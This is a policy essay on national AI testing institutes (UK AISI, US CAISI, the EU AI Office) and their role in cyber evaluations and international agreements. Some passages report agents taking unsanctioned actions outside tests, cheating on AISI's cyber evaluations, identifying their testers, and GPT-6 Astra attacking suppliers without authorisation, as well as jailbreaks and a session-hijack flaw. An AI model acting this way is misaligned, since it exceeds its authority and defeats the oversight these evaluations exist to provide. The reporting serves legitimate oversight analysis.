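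AISI's testers spent five months building Zero Energy, a cybersecurity test, and a model passed it the first time they used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A government needs people who keep building new tests, because it can't rely on the same ones indefinitely.

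Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's admission that a configuration error had put the models further inside the network than the designers intended. The testers had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The network had automated protection software, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that these models can take over a small, carefully configured network from a position inside it when nobody responds. AISI described this result as a minimum, since more money, better scaffolding or human guidance could improve it.

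The same day, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to fix known vulnerabilities within hours and take offline any old systems they can't monitor. He said the experiment did not prove AI could defeat any hardened organisation or get past a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also acknowledged that the advice was not new, although it had become more urgent.

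OpenAI had already announced that both Astra models had reached its own "critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, and AISI's result supported that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. The government also learned from its own test which kind of network had failed and how. Because the NCSC had reviewed that network's security, it could immediately turn the result into advice.

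An expert panel couldn't have done what government testing did. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI could not reliably carry out a long attack alone, which fitted the evidence available then but held for less than a year.

### When a test causes harm

In some 2026 test runs with live internet access, at AISI and elsewhere, AI agents took unsanctioned actions outside the test. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming them, it tightened control over internet access, began monitoring runs in real time, and reconsidered the design of its tests and test environments. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute could resume most of its work by 1 October.

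Testing for dangerous capabilities requires encouraging a model to do harmful things. When a government does the testing, a failure becomes a matter for ministers, and possibly for foreign governments too if the agents reach people abroad. The incident was also awkward for AISI because it advises AI companies on good practice and had to admit that its own precautions had been inadequate. AISI disclosed the incident and later published a study of why the model had behaved that way, which was better than hiding it, but an outside investigation would have been more convincing.

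The pause also showed a weakness in relying on one team. AISI's most dangerous cyber tests stopped during it, and no other public body in Britain was obviously ready to take them over. The private evaluators and the American institute could have run their own tests, but they do not answer to British ministers.

Safer tests are also less realistic. AISI ran Zero Energy without an internet connection, while a real attacker could look up documentation and download tools. So some future models may fail in a sealed network but succeed outside it.

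Models also try to get round the tests. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In April it had described an agent in a sealed environment on its platform that identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of the human operators and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can identify its tester may behave differently, so someone has to read the records of its work as well as its score. That reading takes time, so Charnock and colleagues' complaint about short access applies here too.

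### What developers still decide

The promises of 2023 took about a year to produce published results from pre-release tests. In February, Hogarth (2024) wrote in *Third progress report* that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun to test leading companies' models before release. In May, AISI mentioned one such model without naming it, but its first published results covered only models that were already public. In November and December, it published results from pre-release tests of two named models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both conducted with the American institute. By mid-2026, it had also announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The largest companies now gave access routinely, but a company could still withdraw it.

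As models improve, they work on tasks for longer, so AISI can do less in a short testing period. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours for a typical successful run on Zero Energy. Twelve such runs in a row would take about three weeks. A tester with less than a week, as AISI had for Claude Sonnet 4.5, would have to run them in parallel, with little time to repeat any that failed. Tests can also miss later improvements, because a developer may keep improving a model after testing ends. AISI got stronger cyber results from the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview than from the one it had tested before.

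Developers also decide how much access AISI gets to a model. AISI often can't train a model further on its own data, although an attacker who stole the model could. The Zero Energy results depended on OpenAI's willingness to provide versions without cyber safeguards. If a company refuses, AISI could still study the public version using its universal jailbreaks, which draw out answers nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards. But it could do this only after the model's release.

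UK AISI needs no permission to test models whose weights (the numbers that make up the model) anyone can download. In 2026 it gave leading models 70 cyber tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which has public weights, did about as well as the strongest closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as one released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A government without any agreements could therefore learn roughly what the closed models of several months ago can do, but only after the weights were out, when nobody can withdraw them.

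AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour showed that a second opinion is valuable but that the institute can do little with it. OpenAI said that its own evaluations found Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations, Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Both claims can be true, because the tests differed and a model may improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. Anyone who read only OpenAI's account would not have learned about the increase in unauthorised attacks.

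After publishing this, AISI could not require OpenAI to do anything. Its own summaries of its work up to October 2026 mention no case where a developer delayed or cancelled a model's release because of AISI's findings. It may have influenced releases in private, and developers do fix weaknesses that government testers report. In 2025, for example, the American institute found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. By combining them with a trick on the AI itself, an attacker could have taken control of a user's session in about half of attempts.

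In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) listed what a government body needs to receive safety information from developers: secure handling of secrets, technical competence, the resources and legal authority to respond, and independence. AISI has the competence but lacks the legal authority. Aviation regulators, as Kolt and colleagues point out, are allowed to carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology. AISI's independence is hard to judge because its access depends on staying on good terms with developers. Its decision not to name companies in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* may reflect caution about losing that access, although the institute says that it only wanted to describe trends.

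### Government testers or independent ones?

One argument for leaving the testing to third-party evaluators is that they can already do it. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on its own collections of cyber tasks. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard challenges in a collection that uses real software and hardware rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for Astra, though neither model solved any of the collection's hardest challenges. On a collection of complete attacks, the average rose from 27% to 59%.

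In AISI's tests on Zero Energy, the older model failed every time and the newer ones never failed, which looks like a sudden leap. Irregular found a large but less abrupt improvement. A long attack exaggerates progress because the model has to clear every obstacle. If there are 20 obstacles, a model with an 80% chance of clearing each one will finish about 1% of the time, while a model with a 99% chance will finish about 82% of the time. Someone who saw only AISI's result might therefore overestimate how far the models had come, though they might not realise from Irregular's result alone that models could now compromise a whole network.

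Outside groups have sometimes had closer access to developers than governments have, as METR did at Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. A developer might well prefer such groups to officials because the work involves reading confidential records, which it might fear a government would use in court. This advantage is not absolute, since AISI has also tested the systems companies use to monitor their own AI.

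Non-profit testers are also independent of the state, so they don't share a government's motives for withholding findings. The director of GCHQ, an intelligence agency that has its own uses for methods of breaking into computers, sat on the Taskforce's first advisory board. Nothing suggests that AISI has held back a finding for GCHQ's benefit, but an outsider can't rule it out. A minister might also prefer not to publish a bad result about a company that was about to invest in Britain.

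Evaluators outside government often depend on developers. They need a company's permission for access, and Kalkar and colleagues found that companies largely control the terms of testing. METR and Redwood couldn't query the model at the centre of the Hugging Face incident. A government at least doesn't need a developer's fee, and Parliament could one day give it a right of access. It can also use secret knowledge about weapons, and in the December test it had the NCSC available to turn the result into advice.

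AISI relies on independent testers. It worked with Irregular on how much computing power a test should allow, and it uses METR's method for estimating the length of task that a model can complete. When AISI applied that method to METR's data on software tasks, it found that the length had been doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The agreement is some evidence that neither organisation's choice of tasks produced the trend.

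Kolt and colleagues proposed a similar mixture in 2024. Developers would report safety information to government, which could then order further tests or run them itself, sometimes with independent auditors. Experts from universities and civil society would also receive the information and advise on what to ask for. Britain has set up the government's part of this but left the reporting voluntary. California's law of September 2026 instead licenses private bodies to assess AI systems. A company's customers can take the licence as evidence that the tester is competent, but it doesn't oblige the company to show that tester an unreleased model.

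## Can an international arrangement rest on national testing bodies?

A few national testing bodies could do much of the technical work for an international agreement on AI, but most could not, and no agreement yet gives any of them that job. Britain and the United States test frontier models with their own staff. The European Union can demand access to a model by law. Most of the other governments that founded an "AI safety institute" after 2023 created an office that coordinates universities, laboratories and ministries. National bodies can also change quickly. The American one has had three names in three years, and in June 2026 the White House told it to stop publishing its results.

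### Testers, coordinators and a regulator

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024 to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it, including to the source code. It can tell a developer to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers began in August 2026.

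AISI has no such powers. The EU's powers also apply to American and Chinese companies, because the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the European market. They don't apply to models kept out of Europe, and they mostly don't apply to models that a company uses only internally.

The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many are lawyers, economists and policy officials. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and authorizes a panel of outside scientists to alert it to risks. The EU started with legal authority and is buying much of the technical skill, whereas Britain hired testers first and put off legislation.

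Other governments mostly built their institutes on existing organisations. Japan placed its institute in a public agency for information technology in February 2024. The institute brings several ministries together and publishes guides on evaluating AI and on simulating attacks against it. Singapore gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. South Korea put its institute inside a state electronics laboratory in November 2024 and planned a staff of about 30. In the same month, Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its institute. It channels much of the research through its National Research Council and CIFAR, an organisation that funds academics.

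In early 2025 France linked four existing state bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and its national testing laboratory, without creating a new legal entity. India chose a "hub and spoke" design, in which a small centre distributes projects to universities and other partners.

The figures in the table cover different things and allow only a rough comparison.

| Body | Who does the testing | Staff | Money |
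|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Its own staff, with contractors | Over 100 technical staff | £66 million a year |
| US CAISI | Its own staff, with other agencies | No published figure | Up to $10 million for 2026, plus a loan |
| EU AI Office | Its own staff, contractors and appointed experts | More than 125 in all roles | About €9 million for outside help with evaluations |
| Japan | The institute coordinates; public bodies and companies contribute | A small office in a public agency | – |
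| Singapore | University researchers | Staff of the university centre | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 |
| Canada | Mainly public and academic researchers | – | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | Staff of a state laboratory, with a consortium | About 30 planned | – |
| France | Four existing state bodies | Staff of those bodies | – |
| India | Universities and other partners | Staff of the partners | – |

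A national body that coordinates testing can draw on real technical capacity. France's testing laboratory had already assessed AI systems, and Korea's state engineers are government employees, as Britain's are. But a coordinator in a country without a frontier developer rarely sees a model before its release, and a university group that works on bias or fake images can't switch to studying cyberattacks at short notice when a minister asks.

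### The American centre

The US Department of Commerce announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, and placed it in NIST. NIST was a sensible choice because it had spent years testing companies' face recognition software on private data. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. Later that year, it and the UK's AISI jointly tested a model from each company.

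Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The testing changed less than his language did. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its focus on cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also had to compare American AI systems with those of "adversaries", look for hidden backdoors in foreign systems, and protect American companies from burdensome foreign rules.

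CAISI never had enough money for this list. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year. According to the think tank IFP, which argues for more funding, a loan from a federal technology fund brought the total to about $15 million. IFP assumes one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 people and leave nothing for computing.

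IFP estimated that CAISI would need $26 million a year to do a minimal version of its job and $84 million to do all of it. The larger figure may be too low. IFP expects tests to last for many years before they need major updates, which would let CAISI move engineers to other work once the tests are built. But a model beat AISI's hardened network the first time testers used it, which suggests that tests become outdated much sooner.

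Congress has been friendlier to CAISI than the White House has. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire.

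By then the administration was taking decisions away from CAISI. In April the White House had made a former Anthropic researcher resign days after he became CAISI's director. In May CAISI announced agreements with three more developers. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* described the agreements as covering tests before and after release. White House officials told CAISI to take the announcement down.

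On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the most capable models. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) explained that security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities under the order, and the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are dangerous enough for special treatment. These agencies need only consult NIST. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The administration finished the detailed testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

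Officials also told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times ran as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI and had reason to, since it already knew CAISI's testers and CAISI could not block a release.

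The ban on publishing had exceptions. In July CAISI released an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and then a joint report with AISI on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Both reports focused on Chinese models. That might be a coincidence, as both models were new and anyone could download them, but a reader in Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was deliberate.

By the end of September the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams, none of which was hiring, on subjects such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents. In October CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer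 to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director.

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, reported that the centre had no permanent director and that the head of NIST was standing in. Two anonymous former officials said that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre influence and money.

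Logan Koepke, of the civil rights organisation Upturn, asked AP what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside evaluators. One answer is that officials need it for decisions only they can take, such as when to warn hospitals and banks. The US government apparently still has this capacity, and the NSA may have strengthened it. But it has lost the public reports, which were mostly useful to researchers, companies and foreign governments.

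### What the network of institutes does

Cooperation between national testing bodies began with pairs of governments. In April 2024 Britain and the United States agreed to develop tests together and run at least one joint exercise on a publicly available model. Britain reached similar understandings with other governments, including Canada and Australia. These agreements are short statements of intent, and either side can stop cooperating without breaking a treaty.

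The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of a statement governments made in Seoul in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some had no institute yet. China and India were not among the founders. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as coordinator. They dropped "Safety" from the name, as the British and American institutes had already done.

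The network's joint tests focused on testing methods. The first, in late 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released for download. Testers from several members checked its general knowledge, its tendency to invent things that weren't in a text it was given, and its performance in different languages. They found that small differences in method and in how each team set up the model could change the results.

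In the second exercise, published in 2025, the members tested two downloadable models with thousands of translated requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The testers also had to check the automated grading by hand, because AI models can grade answers wrongly, particularly in languages they handle less well. A third exercise covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber tasks.

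Members with few staff could contribute to the exercises. A team in Nairobi can judge whether a Swahili answer is harmful much better than one in London. But the members mostly chose models that anyone could download, so no government had to share an unreleased model or a secret test. The exercises show that members can agree on a procedure when little depends on the result.

More depended on the British and American test of Kimi K3, because it compared a Chinese product with American ones. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The institutes used two tests. In the first, ExploitBench from Carnegie Mellon University, a model receives a known flaw in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser, and tries to turn it into a working attack. There are 41 such flaws. The second was AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated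 company network. The Decoder gave the results:

| | ExploitBench score | Flaws turned into full control of the target | Average steps completed in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US models | 76.2% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | None | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | None | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping. The testers had switched off the American models' filters to compare the models' capabilities. Finding out what an ordinary customer could get from each model would have required a different test.

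The two institutes have also reached similar results without coordinating. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged the model's cyber abilities to be similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI separately put GLM-5.2 about four months behind the strongest closed models. The agreement is reassuring, but the institutes develop tests together and so may share mistakes.

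### Secrets and closeness to ministers

A national testing body can examine material that a state would not show to foreigners. CAISI requires its employees to be American citizens, and the new American cyber test is classified. An international agency would have to hire citizens of rival states, who could leak what they learned. Trager and colleagues preferred national regulators because of this concern.

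But the same secrecy makes a result hard to use abroad. If the NSA decides that a model is too dangerous for general release, it can tell France, but it can't show France the test, because the test might reveal what the NSA knows about breaking into computers. France would have to trust the finding or run its own test.

Closeness to ministers has a similar drawback. It let Britain's cybersecurity agency turn AISI's result into advice at once, but it also let the White House stop CAISI's reports. An international agency would also be subject to politics, as the IAEA is through its dependence on its members, but no single government could stop its reports with an instruction.

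### Cost and access

At IFP's rate, a team of ten would cost about $3.5 million a year, and perhaps a fifth more with computing and contractors. That rate reflects American salaries, so many countries could pay less. This weakens the argument that few states can afford testers, at least for a small team. Ten people could not have built AISI's hardened network in five months, but they could run existing tests, some of which AISI gives away, and tell a minister whether a developer's claims were plausible.

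Specialists are harder to find than money, and every new institute recruits partly from the others. Access to unreleased models is even harder to get. A developer has good reasons to show such a model to the government of the country where it is based, but few to show it to the other 190 or so, and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak.

Most countries will therefore have to rely on someone else's test, hire a team jointly, or wait for models they can download, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, in which case any warning comes after the release.

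### Would a rival believe the result?

The American testing centre's official mandate gives a rival state an easy reason to dismiss any result it dislikes. Suppose the United States and China agree not to release any model that can carry out a complete attack on a company network, and the United States then announces that a Chinese model can do this. China could reply that the centre's mandate is to help ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards and guard American companies against foreign regulation, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A body with that mandate may still run honest tests, and the reports on Chinese models contain some favourable findings. NIST, for instance, found GLM-5.2 potentially more robust than other Chinese open-weight models against attempts to hijack or jailbreak it.

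British involvement would help only a little, since Britain is an American ally. It matters more whether China can repeat the test. ExploitBench comes from a university and Kimi K3 is available for download, so Chinese researchers could check much of the Kimi K3 part of the comparison themselves. They would have more trouble checking the American models, which the institutes tested without the usual filters. Public tests are easier to trust, but developers can train their models on them. A treaty would probably need secret questions kept by a jointly chosen team, which would itself be a small international institution.

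Honest testers can also disagree by chance. Kimi K3 completed the network attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, a second team that ran ten attempts would see no successes about 35% of the time (0.9^10). One government would then report that the model can carry out the attack, and the other that it can't. Differences in computing budget or in the software around the model would make such disagreements more likely. The Llama exercise's finding that small choices of method change results is therefore especially useful to treaty writers. An agreement would have to fix the number of attempts, the computing budget and the pass mark in advance, and say who settles disputes.

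The network's members haven't promised one another to hold back any model, so there is no compliance to check. A member can't demand to examine a model in another member's country, and China doesn't belong to the network. The network can develop methods and train people that would be useful if governments made a treaty, but this work isn't verification.

National testers could verify an AI treaty if it gave them enough access. American and Russian inspectors could verify START because it gave each side the right to visit the other's bases. A similar AI treaty would have to give British or Chinese testers the right to examine American models on American premises. None of the agreements between institutes comes close to granting this.

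### Have newer proposals repaired the omission?

Proposals written since 2024 explain in much more detail than earlier ones how compliance with an agreement could be checked. Wasil and colleagues list ten verification methods in a 2024 paper. A state can use some without the other side's cooperation, such as studying satellite images, energy use, customs records and financial flows, or listening to whistleblowers. Others need consent, such as inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The rest depend on special hardware that would reveal where a chip is or what it is doing.

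This list partly fills the gap. It names things an inspector could look at, which Nindler's and Chesterman's plans did not, and the methods that work without consent require a state to have capable analysts of its own. But from most of the methods, an inspector would learn who has how much computing power and little about what a finished model can do. Only the developer visit resembles a model evaluation, and an inspector would need skills like AISI's to learn anything from it.

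*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and others at the campaign group ControlAI, combines national and international institutions. National regulators would license the development of powerful models. An international commission would limit computing power, and an international laboratory would do the most advanced research under tight control. The laboratory resembles the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which was also meant to stay ahead of the people it supervised. Of the plans here, *A Narrow Path* does the most to repair the omission, because both the states and the international body would have technically competent people. It is also among the least likely to happen soon, since the leading developers would have to hand their most valuable work to a common institution.

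The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, require monitoring of smaller ones, and gather AI chips into facilities that inspectors could monitor. An international technical body would verify compliance, while states continued their own intelligence gathering. The draft does provide for technical staff, but they would mostly be experts on chips and data centres.

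The turn from models to chips makes sense because inspectors can count chips and a developer can't make a chip appear weaker than it is, whereas an evaluation can't prove that a model lacks an ability. But the limit on computing power is a proxy for danger, and the relation between the two keeps changing. As developers learn to do more with the same computing power, training runs below the limit will produce more capable models. Somebody then has to test models to decide where the new limit belongs, much as the Atomic Development Authority would have had to do with denatured uranium.

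In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a much lighter institution, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The panel summarises existing research once a year for a global dialogue among governments and may not prescribe policy. The Assembly appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections.

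The panel fills almost none of the gaps in the proposals made before 2023. It is close to the intergovernmental panel that Kemp and colleagues recommended to the UN in 2019, except that governments don't run it. That proposal left open how a panel would get its information, and this one relies on what others publish. It has no laboratory and no right to access models. It does help countries without their own testers, because its members come from every region and can explain the evidence to governments that distrust a British or American institute.

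The panel can use national testers' results only if the testers publish them, and the two best-placed testers now publish less than they know. Prime Minister Burnham has offered AISI's experts to other countries. This needs no treaty and could help a government question a developer or train its first few testers. Britain would still decide which countries got the help and what its experts could tell them about models seen under agreements with the companies.
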